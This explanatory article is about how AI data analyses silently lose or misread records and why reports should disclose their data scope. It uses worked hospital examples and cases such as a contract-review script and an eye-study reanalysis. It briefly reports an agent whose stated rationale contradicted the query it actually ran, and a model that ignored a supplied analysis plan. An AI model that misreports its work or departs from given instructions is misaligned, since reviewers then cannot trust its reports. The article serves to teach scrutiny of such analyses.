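# Transparency About Which Data an AI Analysis Considered

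## What does it mean to disclose the data an analysis considered?

People give AI systems data that they have no time to read themselves, such as a year of incident reports, a folder of contracts or a database of customer accounts, and get back a figure or a summary. Disclosing the data that the analysis considered means telling the reader its *data scope*, which is the sources, records, fields, time period and versions behind the result, and naming what the analysis left out. This disclosure covers only the data someone supplies for one task, and an analysis can still be bad when its scope is fully disclosed.

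An analysis needs to disclose its scope largely because AI systems often cannot take in everything they are given. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, reads text as *tokens*, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its *context window* is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. *Context windows*, a developer's guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the window as "working memory" that has to hold the model's answer as well as the material. All four models in Anthropic's current range have windows of one million tokens, according to its *Models overview*. That is roughly 555,000 words by the count in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026); older Claude models, which divide text into tokens differently, fit about 750,000 words into the same number. Ten thousand incident reports of 300 words each come to three million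 words, more than five times what fits.

Developers have two common ways around the limit. *Retrieval* means searching a collection and passing only the best-matching passages to the model. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps with tools. It runs code or opens a file, then uses the result to choose its next step. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy risks, defines a data agent as one whose task is to query, retrieve, transform, join and summarise data and to act on them. The more autonomous ones write their own queries and choose which sources to combine, without a human inspecting each action. So the person who asked the question may never see which data the agent accessed. She has to rely on the final report unless she goes through the machine record of the run.

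### From the question to the report

A hypothetical hospital asks an AI system what share of its 10,000 incident reports describe severe cases. The hospital's export file holds 9,400 of them. The system loads 8,000, and its code then drops 400 because a field is blank, so it computes the share from the remaining 7,600. The only description of the data in the final report is "the incident reports were analysed".

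| Stage | Definition | Incident reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested data | Everything the question asks about, whether or not anyone has collected it in one place | 10,000 | The hospital asks about all of them |
| Available data | The part of the requested data that the system could reach | 9,400 | The export lacks 600 |
| Delivered data | The part of the available data that reached the model or that its code loaded | 8,000 | The system leaves 1,400 unloaded |
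| Used data | The part of the delivered data that entered the computation or judgement behind the result | 7,600 | The code drops 400 with a blank field |
| Reported scope | What the final report presents as analysed | No number | "the incident reports were analysed" |

*Coverage* is the amount of data used divided by the amount requested, here 7,600 / 10,000 = 76%. It is also the product of the shares that survive each step, 0.94 × 0.851 × 0.95. An agent that divides by the amount of data it loaded gets 95%, and one that divides by the amount in the export gets 81%. Both figures are too high because the hospital asked about 10,000 incident reports. The agent may have no way of knowing that number if it isn't in the export. If nobody knows how much data was requested, the entry for coverage should be "unknown".

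A gap can open between any two stages. When the available data falls short of the data requested, it is usually because the records are stored in several places. *Digital Health Data Quality Issues*, a systematic review, found that scholars regularly described patients' records as incomplete because the data was spread across multiple systems, some of it behind portals. An export from one of those systems can be free of errors and still lack some of the data the question was about.

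The next gap, between available and delivered data, often comes from the tools an agent uses to reach a source. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 tools in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for AI agents that includes an interface to the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In many of the failures, the source was working but the interface returned only part of its data. Some fields were missing, a filter did not work, or the agent received only some pages of results. Missing data or fields were the most frequent issue, occurring 38 times. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, not as an estimate of how often tools fail in general.

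An analysis can also lose data after the system has received it. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combined two tables with an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both. The join ran without an error but dropped one year of data. With text, the loss can be harder to spot. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of AI models as judges of research agents, includes a constructed case about mice kept in enriched surroundings. The agent has retrieved a review and a primary study that both report lower inflammation, but the altered version of its reasoning omits both findings and goes straight to what remains uncertain. It still reads plausibly because the evidence did have a gap.

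The hospital's report is vague about the difference between the data used and the scope reported, but a report can also be wrong about it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes an agent that claimed in its rationale to have excluded trial accounts, although the query it ran included them. The analysis used more data than it reported, so a reader who trusts the rationale will wrongly believe that the figure excludes trial accounts.

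Scope mistakes are common enough to matter, at least on test problems. Yan and colleagues examined the runs of DS-STAR, an existing data-analysis agent, on 1,054 benchmark tasks. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 delivered a wrong result with no sign of failure, which they call a silent error. Wrong scope or selection was the most frequent kind, accounting for 17.6% of all delivered results. The category includes wrong selections of any sort, so lost records explain only some of it. It was also the most frequent kind, at 15.6%, in the new system that the researchers built to catch silent errors.

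### Coverage of what?

The hospital's 76% is the share of records the system loaded, which doesn't show how much of each record it read. If each incident report has three pages of equal length and the system reads only the first page of each report it loads, coverage by record is still 76%, but coverage by length of text is about 25%. If the system had loaded all 10,000 reports, coverage by record would be 100%, but two thirds of the text would remain unread. An actual AI review of US veterans' contracts had this problem because it worked from their first pages.

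Missing records can also cluster in time. Suppose the 10,000 incident reports span one year. The missing 2,400 might be spread evenly over the twelve months, or they might be nearly all of the reports from the last quarter. Coverage by record is 76% either way, but in the second case the hospital can learn almost nothing from the analysis about the autumn or about a ward that opened in October. Fields need a separate count, because an analysis may include every record but lack the column for the ward or the free-text column in which nurses describe what went wrong.

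For these reasons, a useful *scope statement* gives coverage separately for records, fields, time period and length of text. The scope statement is the part of a report that sets out what the question called for, what the analysis used, what it left out and why. Health researchers divide completeness in a comparable way. *Digital Health Data Quality Issues* reports a well-accepted definition with four aspects: whether observations about a patient exist at all, whether all the desired kinds of data are there, whether values recur often enough over time, and whether the data suffice to predict an outcome. The review adds that papers rarely examine the four systematically and tend to discuss completeness as a whole, which a scope statement should avoid.

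Even when an analysis covers all the records, it may use a field or filter that means something other than what the question needs. Such a field or filter is a *mis-specified input*. Dutta and Moharir give the example of a clinical analysis that selects patients by the date of a visit when the question concerns the date of diagnosis. Record counts would not reveal this error, and a scope statement helps only if it names the field.

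### Three things it is not

Disclosing the scope of an analysis is different from explaining the model's reasoning, though the two are easy to confuse. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's risk framework (now under revision), distinguishes transparency, which can answer "what happened" in a system, from explainability, which can answer "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability, which can answer "why". Scope belongs under "what happened". Suppose the hospital's system gave a complete explanation of its method, showing that it counted an incident as severe if the patient needed further treatment, applied that rule to each report and divided the count by the total. Every step could be sound, and the hospital would still not know that the total was 7,600.

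Documenting a model's training data is different from disclosing the data an analysis considered. Training data are the large corpus from which a developer builds a model, long before any hospital uploads a file. The context window holds what the model can refer to while it writes a particular answer. Anthropic's guide draws this distinction, but NIST discusses the provenance of training data under the same heading of transparency, which may lead readers to confuse the two. Anthropic also publishes a training-data cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1 (June 2026). Such facts help a buyer judge the model, but they don't show whether it read a particular incident report.

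Citation is the closest of the three, and probably the most misleading, because a page full of references looks thorough. Suppose the hospital's final report states that falls on night shifts were the most common severe incident, and cites incident reports 112, 2,045 and 6,310. A reviewer opens all three and finds that each describes a severe fall at night. The citations are correct, but they would look the same whether the system had read all 10,000 incident reports, 7,600 of them, or only those three. Each citation links the claim to one source, but "most common" is a claim about the whole set, so a few citations can't establish it.

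US intelligence agencies treat citing sources and summarizing the source base as separate duties. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the office that oversees those agencies, lists source reference citations and source summary statements as different devices and tells analysts to use a combination. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the companion directive on analytic standards, strongly encourages summary statements, which it describes as a "holistic assessment of the strengths or weaknesses in the source base".

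### Why a reviewer needs the scope

A reviewer can check a calculation by redoing it and a quotation by looking it up, because both are in the report. Records that never reached the analysis leave nothing in the report to check, so she can confirm every line and become more confident in a figure based on three quarters of the data. How much the 2,400 missing records could change the hospital's share of severe cases depends on what they contain, and she can't investigate that until she knows they are missing.

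Auditors have long worked with this limit. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, states that an auditor cannot detect an understatement caused by omitted items "by sampling the recorded items". The auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. To find sales that a company shipped but never recorded, she starts from the shipping documents and looks for each one in the sales ledger. Starting from the ledger would not reveal those sales, however many entries she checked. The hospital's reviewer likewise needs a list of incident reports that does not come from the analysis, and a scope statement to compare with it.

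Having another AI model do the review does not remove the difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges of clinical notes can verify what is in a note but are poor at noticing what is missing. An independent panel verified an omission in 87 (about 15%) of 565 real notes written by three deployed AI products.

A reviewer also needs to know the scope to judge which negative findings to believe. Yan and colleagues' system applies this principle to filters. If a complete list of the values in a country column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the system rejects a filter for "United States" because it would match nothing. If the system has seen only a preview of the column, it does not reject the filter, because the value may occur further down. In the hospital example, "No incident report mentions a faulty infusion pump" is a strong finding if the system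 read 10,000 incident reports, a weaker one if it read 7,600, and close to worthless if it read only first pages.

### Declared and silent narrowing

Using only part of the data is often the right decision. The PCAOB's standard allows sampling because reducing the remaining uncertainty may not justify the time and money needed to examine everything. In one of its examples, the auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50, and projects $60,000 for the whole. This projection from 5% of the items is defensible because the auditor knows the population's size and how she chose the sample, and she then considers the risk that the sample is misleading. The hospital's system used 76% but supports a weaker inference, because nobody chose the 7,600 or can tell whether they resemble the rest.

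*Silent narrowing* occurs when an analysis uses less data than was requested and the report does not disclose the shortfall. It can be deliberate, as when an analyst drops difficult cases without saying so, or accidental, as when a system's file loader stops early without an error message. The hospital's system could have avoided silent narrowing with two sentences: "This analysis used 7,600 of 10,000 incident reports. The export lacked 600, the system did not load a further 1,400, and it excluded 400 because a field was blank." This disclosure would not have made the share of severe cases more accurate, but the hospital could then have found the other 2,400 reports or decided that it did not need them.

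To write those sentences, a system has to keep track of the data it loses. The system that Yan and colleagues built does some of this while it explores a set of files. Its accompanying reports identify the sources it inspected, the portions it passed to the model, and the content it left out because of inspection limits. Such a record still covers only the files that the system could reach. It would have included the 1,400 incident reports that the hospital's system failed to load, but not the 600 that were missing from the export. Only someone who knew of the original 10,000 could have reported those.

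## How does data get cut off before the model reads it?

Of the 2,400 incident reports missing from the hospital's analysis, 2,000 were lost before the system computed anything. Losses this early usually have ordinary causes, such as a broken feed or a file format limit, and careful analysis afterwards does not recover the records. Disclosure depends mainly on whether the loss leaves a trace that someone could report in a scope statement.

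| Cause | Where the loss happens | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete feed | Between the source system and the central store that the AI system queries | Often none in the store; a count from the source system would show the gap |
| Access permissions | At the account through which the AI system works | Usually none, because a search omits files the account cannot open |
| File format | When software converts or opens a file | Sometimes an error, sometimes a shorter file that opens normally |
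| Discarded images | When software extracts the text of a document | Perhaps a caption or a "see chart" with no chart |
| Cut at a fixed length | In the code that passes text to the model | A number in the code or settings |
| Retrieval | Between the search index and the model | A list of the passages returned, if the system keeps one |
| Cap on tool output | At the tool that an agent calls | A total or a "next page" marker, if the tool passes it on |

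### Feeds that arrive incomplete

Large organisations often copy records from many working systems into one central store and run their analyses there. An AI tool that queries the store cannot read records that were never copied into it. The US Department of Defense's central store, Advana, held about 65.7 petabytes of data from 437 source systems in May 2025. It gives military and civilian decision makers AI tools to analyse this data.

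The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined the feeds from the 387 nonfinancial systems that supply data to Advana. The office that runs Advana had not implemented checks to ensure that the data it received was accurate and complete, and it did not notify the owners of source systems when a transfer went wrong. It had connected 78 of the 387 systems without a data sharing agreement, which makes both sides responsible for complete transmission. An analyst using Advana might therefore be unable to tell a month with few accidents from a month in which the feed of accident reports broke down.

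The auditors concluded that the office had "limited assurance" that the transferred data were accurate and complete, which is a weaker claim than saying that records are missing. They tested some of the controls, including the error notices, on only three systems. Officials said they had not thought the federal security standard behind these controls applied to every source system, and also blamed staff shortages. Management agreed with two of the twelve recommendations. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that the office plans to reduce its use of data sharing agreements over the next two years and keep them for nonstandard cases.

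Independent examiners have since given the department's War Data Platform a clean opinion, according to MyChesCo's *War Data Platform Clears Audit-Control Review*. That opinion covers controls over financial reporting, so it doesn't address the inspector general's criticism of the non-financial feeds.

### Permissions

Even when records are stored in the right place, an AI system can't read them if the account it works through lacks permission to open them. ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, can search a company's Google Drive, SharePoint or Microsoft Teams. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, each user's existing Google or Microsoft permissions still apply, and administrators can add content controls. Such limits are appropriate, since few hospitals would want a chatbot to open the psychiatric ward's files for all staff, but they make the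 data scope depend on who is asking. If the psychiatric ward keeps its incident reports in a restricted folder, the medical director and a nurse from another ward can ask the same question on the same day and get different figures for the share of cases that were severe.

Shared tools make it harder to notice that data is missing. Members of an Enterprise workspace can now question ChatGPT in a Slack or Teams channel. Everyone in the conversation sees the reply, but the permissions of the connected accounts determine what ChatGPT could read. A colleague with wider access may assume that the answer covers everything she can see. ChatGPT may have no indication that files are missing, because a search generally leaves out files the accounts can't open without returning an error.

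### Limits in the file format

File formats can cut off data, as happened in a well-known case that did not involve a language model. In autumn 2020, Public Health England loaded positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories into templates in Excel's old XLS format, which holds at most 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, so one template had room for only about 1,400 cases, and the process left off the rest. Public Health England announced that 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily figures.

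The people who had tested positive did get their results, but contact tracers received the cases late, which delayed warnings to people those patients might have infected. In *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (2020), Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber treated the accident as a natural experiment, comparing areas where many cases went missing with similar areas where few did. They associated the delay with more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 additional deaths. Those figures depend on the areas having been otherwise comparable. That is plausible, since a row limit has nothing to do with local conditions, but the missing cases were not randomly assigned.

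The format of a file also determines how a chatbot reads it. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a guide for customers, describes three main routes. ChatGPT extracts the text of a PDF or Word file, hands a spreadsheet to Python code, and interprets a picture as an image. If the hospital exports its incident reports as a spreadsheet, the code can count every row, but the model may never read the nurses' descriptions of what happened in full. OpenAI gives the example of a file with ten rows of text to translate. ChatGPT will try to translate them with a Python library, which is less accurate than having the model do it.

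If the same incident reports are exported as a PDF, the model reads the nurses' words, but only up to a length limit. A table saved as JSON, a common format for exchanging data, is also read as text unless the user asks for code. A count based on a long JSON table may therefore cover only part of it.

Text extraction can also lose pictures. According to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, in June 2026 only ChatGPT Enterprise read the images in PDFs, and for other plans and document types ChatGPT would "discard any images". OpenAI's current help page, *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, states that ChatGPT can now analyse the charts and diagrams in a PDF that a user attaches to a chat. If the user saves the same PDF as a project file, or as background knowledge for a custom chatbot, ChatGPT may leave out the embedded images. An annual report that gives its sales figures only in a chart would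 then reach the model without them. A scanned contract can lose even more, because every page is an image and there may be no digital text to extract.

Some limits trigger a visible error, as when a ChatGPT user or organisation runs out of storage. Limits on audio are less clear. On the fastest setting of GPT-6, OpenAI's current chat model, a recording can be up to six minutes long. ChatGPT may process longer recordings in sections, but OpenAI describes this as "best-effort" and warns that very long ones may time out. OpenAI also notes that a recording can be attached successfully even when transcription is unavailable, so a successful upload doesn't prove that ChatGPT has processed the contents.

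### The first 10,000 characters of a contract

Programmers who have to fit long documents into a model sometimes cut every document at the same length. Sahil Lavingia did this in March 2025 at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans. He was a software engineer for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and an executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA says it has 76,000 contracts, while Lavingia put the number at 90,000. He finished the first version of his code on his second day in the job. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported on it in June 2025.

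The script ran each contract through a language model twice. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second assessed whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel, and the model was instructed to spare anything that directly supported patient care. On both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters, about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate, which would be an eighth of a 20,000-word contract.

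The first pages of a contract contain mostly sparse summary information, so the cut removed much of what the model needed. For example, Lavingia instructed the model to flag contracts connected with diversity programmes, but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that information about such programmes was very unlikely to appear in the opening pages. The model also had to judge from those pages whether prices were reasonable, with no guidance on what the VA normally pays.

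The cut doesn't explain every error. The model reported that around 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had picked an irrelevant number from the page. In others the script had mis-specified the input by giving the model an outdated version of the contract, which led it to report too large an amount. The model may have read that version correctly, and a check of how much text it had read would have found nothing wrong. The correct values were available in public databases such as USASpending.

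For one contract, the model filled in every field as "not found" and still marked it for cancellation. Its explanation began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support", and then treated the contract as one for administrative services. The contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts that employees use to reposition patients, and the contract's text described them as critical safety devices. ProPublica does not trace the empty fields to the 10,000-character cut, and a file that failed to load could have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, the script treated missing data as a reason to cancel. Sending any contract with no information to a person, marked as unread, would have been safer.

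Lavingia acknowledged flaws in the code. Experts had been puzzled by its limit on input length, since OpenAI's models accept inputs more than 50 times as long. He said he had to use an older model for which the VA had already signed a contract. This is a partial defence, because an older model may well have a smaller context window, but a programmer can split a long contract into parts and give them to the model one after another if they accept that it takes more time and money.

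Lavingia also stressed that other people would vet his list before anyone cancelled a contract, and he said that VA staff had later corrected the wrong amounts. The VA's press secretary told ProPublica that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each decision several times. Human review can catch a contract that a script flagged by mistake, but it is less likely to catch one that the script failed to flag because the relevant clause was on page 30. Lavingia's list put the "munchable" contracts at the top, which would have drawn attention away from the others below.

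The reviewers could also do their job better if they knew about the cut. Lavingia published a version of the script on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in late March 2025. Anyone who read it could find the limit, but a contracting officer who had only the list would have had no reason to look.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The VA has disclosed little about how it made these decisions, so it is unclear whether the tool caused the cancellations. Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, later wrote to the VA's inspector general to request an investigation. According to ProPublica, they complained that the list of cancelled contracts the VA shared with them in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".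 Their letter is not an official finding about the tool.

### Reading some of a file and searching the rest

A system can lose less than Lavingia's script did by giving the model as much text as fits and making the rest searchable. ChatGPT Enterprise does this, according to OpenAI's guide to file uploads. If the uploaded text documents total less than 110,000 tokens, all of their text goes into the context window. If a single document is longer than that, ChatGPT inserts the first 110,000 tokens and sends the rest only to a search index. If several documents together exceed the limit, it divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then allocates another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each document remains.

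With three files of 20,000, 60,000 and 200,000 tokens, splitting the first 55,000 tokens evenly gives each file 18,333 and leaves 225,000 tokens outside the context window. The second 55,000 covers 24.4% of those, so each file gets 24.4% of its remaining tokens included.

| Length of file | Even split | Left over | Proportional share | Read directly | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
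| 20,000 | 18,333 | 1,667 | 407 | 18,741 | 94% |
| 60,000 | 18,333 | 41,667 | 10,185 | 28,519 | 48% |
| 200,000 | 18,333 | 181,667 | 44,407 | 62,741 | 31% |

The model reads 39% of the upload directly. It would have read 55% of the longest file if the user had uploaded that file alone, so adding the other two documents reduced how much of it the model read. Even the short file, which would easily have fitted by itself, loses about 1,260 tokens, or two pages by OpenAI's rule of thumb. OpenAI specifies that ChatGPT starts from the beginning of a single document. If it does the same with several, the short file loses its last two pages, which in a contract may well contain the amendments.

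The rule would affect the hospital much more. At about three quarters of a word per token, 110,000 tokens hold roughly 275 incident reports of 300 words each. The model would read fewer than 3% of the 10,000 reports directly and rely on searches for the rest.

These figures come from the guide as it stood in June 2026 and may no longer be exact, since OpenAI warned in it that the details could change without notice. Parts of the guide were already out of date. It gave 128,000 tokens as the largest context window when OpenAI was listing 196,000 for one of its GPT-5.5 models. The guide is still in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* help collection, with a reworded description. Enterprise customers have since moved to GPT-6, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* gives no context window for it. A larger window would raise the percentages in the table, but an upload that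 exceeds it would still be partly read and partly searched.

### Why questions about a whole file suffer most

When a user asks a question, the model writes a search phrase, and the index returns the passages that match it best by keyword and meaning. This works well if the answer is in one place. OpenAI's example of a suitable question is "What is the HR policy for early retirement?" The relevant passage probably contains those words or similar ones, and it doesn't matter that the model never reads the rest of the document.

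A question about the whole file needs all the passages, but a search returns only a few. In the example above, about 137,000 tokens of the longest file are only in the index. Suppose the index stores them as 275 passages of 500 tokens each and a search returns the best 20. (The passage length and the number returned are invented, since the guide gives neither.) If the answer is in one passage, the search succeeds whenever that passage is in the top 20. If the user wants to know the file's main complaint, or how many of its clauses limit liability, the model works from only 20 of the 275 passages, or about 7% of the indexed text.

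Those 20 are also a poor sample of the rest, because a search selects passages that resemble the question. If the hospital asks how serious its patients' falls are, the index may well return the most vivid accounts of serious falls, and a model that generalises from them will overstate how serious the falls are.

More searches help up to a point. According to OpenAI, the GPT models that the guide covers run one search per prompt. Its o-series models, an older line built for step-by-step reasoning, typically run two or three and may struggle with a question that needs more. Finding the HR policy for every US state would take about fifty searches. OpenAI advises users to ask about the states one at a time, and to summarise a large set of documents one by one before asking for a summary of the summaries. With both methods, the user rather than the system has to make sure the whole file is covered,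 and has to know that this is necessary.

Negative answers are the riskiest. To help users audit ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI suggests instructing it to give the section and exact text behind each answer, and to reply "No information found" when the document doesn't contain one. The quoted text helps users check what ChatGPT found. But if the document is longer than the context window, "No information found" means only that the answer wasn't in the text the model read or the passages the search returned. A user can check whether text was missed by asking about something they know is on the last page.

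### How other providers handle long files

Other companies make similar compromises but set different limits. Unique AI's *Upload & Chat*, the help page of a business chat service, says that an attached file becomes part of the AI's context for every answer in the conversation. It also says that for a large document, the assistant retrieves the most relevant sections instead of loading the entire file. A user who read only the first statement would wrongly think that the AI had all of a long contract in its context.

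Langdock, which also sells AI tools to businesses, changes how an agent reads documents based on how many are attached. A user can attach up to 50 files. With up to 20 documents, the agent gets a preview of all of them in its context window. With more than 20, it uses file lists and file tools to reach text documents, so adding a twenty-first document can change how the agent reads the first twenty. The agent then has to choose which files to open, and it may never open some. However, a system can log each use of a file tool, which could give a reviewer a better record than text inserted out of the user's view.

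In all three products, the model may not read all of an attached file. The companies explain this in their help pages, but someone who receives a summary from a colleague has little reason to look there.

### Caps on what a tool returns

Agents that query databases run into the same problem. Many databases split long results into pages of, say, 100 records and include the total number of matches or a marker that more pages follow. An agent that asks a trial registry for every trial of a drug might receive only the first 100 of 2,340 matches. If it sees the total, it can request the other 23 pages or report that it read only one. If the software between the agent and the registry removes the total, the 100 trials look like the complete answer. The audit of ToolUniverse found tools that returned only some pages of results in this way.

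The software that runs an agent may also shorten what the model sees of a result, even when the agent's code has loaded all of it. The Python library pandas, which is widely used for working with tables, shows only the first and last five rows of a long table, with a line of dots between them and the total number of rows underneath. A model that judges the quality of 8,000 incident reports from that display has seen only ten of them. It can still report this correctly, because the display includes the dots and the total.

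## How are records lost or misread during the analysis itself?

The hospital's code removed 400 of the 8,000 incident reports that the system had loaded. Losses at this stage usually come from ordinary commands that run without an error. These losses should be easier to trace than those from a broken feed, since the code that caused them may still exist. But someone has to read the code and understand what the question required.

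### How working code drops records

Suppose the hospital counts an incident as severe if it added at least three days to the patient's stay. Six invented incident reports show what can go wrong.

| Incident report | Extra days | Ward code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | W01 |
| 2 | 3 | W02 |
| 3 | 3 | W02 |
| 4 | 7 | W-03 |
| 5 | (blank) | W01 |
| 6 | 12 | W04 |

A separate list gives the names of wards W01, W02 and W03. Ward W04 opened in October and nobody has added it yet. The next table shows the result of applying each command on its own to all six reports.

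| Command | Reports that remain | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Select severe cases with "more than 3 days" | 4, 6 | Reports 2 and 3 are exactly on the boundary |
| Add ward names with an inner join | 1, 2, 3, 5 | "W-03" does not match "W03", and W04 is not on the list |
| Remove rows with a blank | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | Report 5 has no entry for extra days |
| Take the first three rows to save time | 1, 2, 3 | The code never reaches the others |

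Five of the six reports include the number of extra days, and four of those five (80%) are severe. If the code adds the ward names and then removes rows with blanks, three reports remain, and two of them (67%) are severe. If the code also tests for "more than 3" instead of "at least 3", it finds no severe cases.

In most programming languages, a filter that includes its boundary value differs by one character from one that excludes it. The difference matters most when many records share that value, as often happens with whole days or test scores.

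Pandas merges tables with an inner join by default, which drops unmatched rows, so an agent can lose records without choosing to. Identifiers that differ slightly between tables are common. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies building data agents, then made a benchmark with the problems they found. In one dataset, a book might be "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another. In a dataset of US government contracts, the researchers swapped characters in the award numbers, such as a zero for the letter O. Agents that weren't given a hint about the swaps never discovered them and returned the wrong answer.

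A join that drops some rows is harder to notice than one that returns none. The system built by Yan and colleagues examines the columns involved whenever a join returns no rows, but a join that drops 5% of its rows would not trigger that check.

By default, the pandas command for removing blanks deletes a row if any column is blank, including columns the analysis does not need. An incident report could disappear from the count of severe cases because nobody filled in the name of the nurse on duty.

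Sampling can be sensible, but the quickest way to sample a file is to read only the top of it. If the hospital's 8,000 reports are in date order and spread evenly over a year, the first 1,000 cover only about the first six and a half weeks, and an agent may not mention that it stopped there. A limit on the number of steps can also cause an agent to leave out records. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) describes a question whose answer is spread over 52 files, one per state, with irregular headers. An agent that opens and cleans them one by one reaches a 30-step limit before it finishes. If it then added up the files it had reached, its national total would leave out many states.

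### Joins that count records twice

Joins can also add rows. Suppose ward W02 changed its name in July from "Surgery" to "Surgical unit", and the list of wards has a row for each name. An inner join returns every match, so reports 2 and 3 each appear twice.

| Row in the joined table | Incident report | Ward name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | General medicine |
| 2 | 2 | Surgery |
| 3 | 2 | Surgical unit |
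| 4 | 3 | Surgery |
| 5 | 3 | Surgical unit |
| 6 | 5 | General medicine |

The table still has six rows, although reports 4 and 6 are missing and reports 2 and 3 each appear twice. Comparing the number of rows before and after the join would not reveal either fault, but counting distinct report numbers would, because that count falls from six to four.

Yan and colleagues give a real example in which an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying how to pair the entries, which produced a tidy table of all 25 combinations. Their own system rejects such a merge before it runs. Wrong transformations made up 12.4% of the results delivered by the older agent and 3.7% of those delivered by their system. Errors of scope improved much less. This difference makes sense because a rule can catch a merge with no pairing condition, but nothing in the data shows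 whether the hospital meant "more than 3" or "at least 3".

Sometimes the duplicates are already in the data when it arrives. Systems that transmit records often resend some after an interruption, and code that updates a running total has to recognise the repeats. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) asked eleven models to write such code for 40 tasks. Each program ran once on a clean batch, then again with the same records arriving late, twice, out of order or after a crash. Depending on the model, 86% to 100% of the programs passed the clean test. Among those that passed, the share that silently produced a wrong result under the harder conditions ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.2% for Codestral, with Claude Opus 5 at 16.7%.

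Warning one model about these hazards cut its silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%. The overall failure rate, which counts both, fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. The warning is still useful because people are more likely to investigate a crash than a wrong total.

### A reanalysis that lost 184 eyes

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*), Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) show how such errors arise in a realistic medical analysis. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from an earlier paper whose first author was Fu. Fu's team had followed 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The team had published its data and code, so every step had a reference answer.

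Claude worked in three modes. In Chat it could not run scripts on its own, in Code it wrote and ran files, and in Cowork it had the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. In each mode, the researchers gave it three kinds of task: proposing research questions, writing and carrying out an analysis plan, and carrying out a plan they supplied. They ran each combination of mode and task three times independently, for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen runs involved an analysis, and 17 of those finished.

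The first analysis measured how long it took an eye to reach a score of at least 70 letters on a standard sight test. The reference analysis included 5,978 eyes.

| Runs | Who wrote the plan | Eyes in the first cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Three Chat and three Code | Claude | 5,794 in all six |
| Three Cowork | Claude | 5,978 in two, 5,794 in one |
| Three Chat and three Code | Researchers | 5,978 in all six |
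| Three Cowork | Researchers | 5,978 in one, 5,809 in one, one failed |

All six Chat and Code runs that wrote their own plan lost the same 184 eyes, about 3% of the cohort. Wu and colleagues trace the loss to a strict inequality where the reference code included the boundary value. Supplying a plan with explicit eligibility criteria fixed this in Chat and Code. Wu and colleagues write that all completed runs with a supplied plan reached the reference cohort size, but their results table lists one at 5,809.

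The medians looked plausible even with eyes missing, so a reviewer could not have relied on them to confirm that the cohort was right. Across the completed runs, the median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years, and the medians for the other two outcomes varied just as little. The error therefore barely affected these estimates, but it might matter more in a dataset where the records on the boundary differ more from the rest.

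In separate sessions without the data, Claude could state the published cohort size of 5,978. When it analysed the data, its code produced 5,794, and its summaries reported that number. This is some evidence that Claude was analysing the data and not reciting the paper. However, Claude did not question the incorrect count, even though it could state the published one.

One of the Cowork runs made the opposite error. The analysis divides each eye's follow-up into intervals, one per row, to account for changes over time. The reference had 35,949 rows. This run used Python instead of R, the statistical language of the original, and divided the intervals too finely, producing 83,088 rows. Concordance, which measures how well a model ranks cases by when they reach the outcome (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better than the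 correct one. The same run also reversed the direction of another finding, reporting as a paradox that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for less time.

The errors affected fields as well as rows. The researchers' plan was to leave the number of injections out of the main statistical model, and it gave Claude the reason, but Claude included the number anyway in some runs. The reference hazard ratio for initial vision was 1.43, meaning that every five additional letters at the start were associated with a 43% higher rate of reaching the target. In four of the eight completed runs with the supplied plan, the ratio was between 1.22 and 1.26. A reviewer who read only the plan would believe that the analysis had excluded the injection count.

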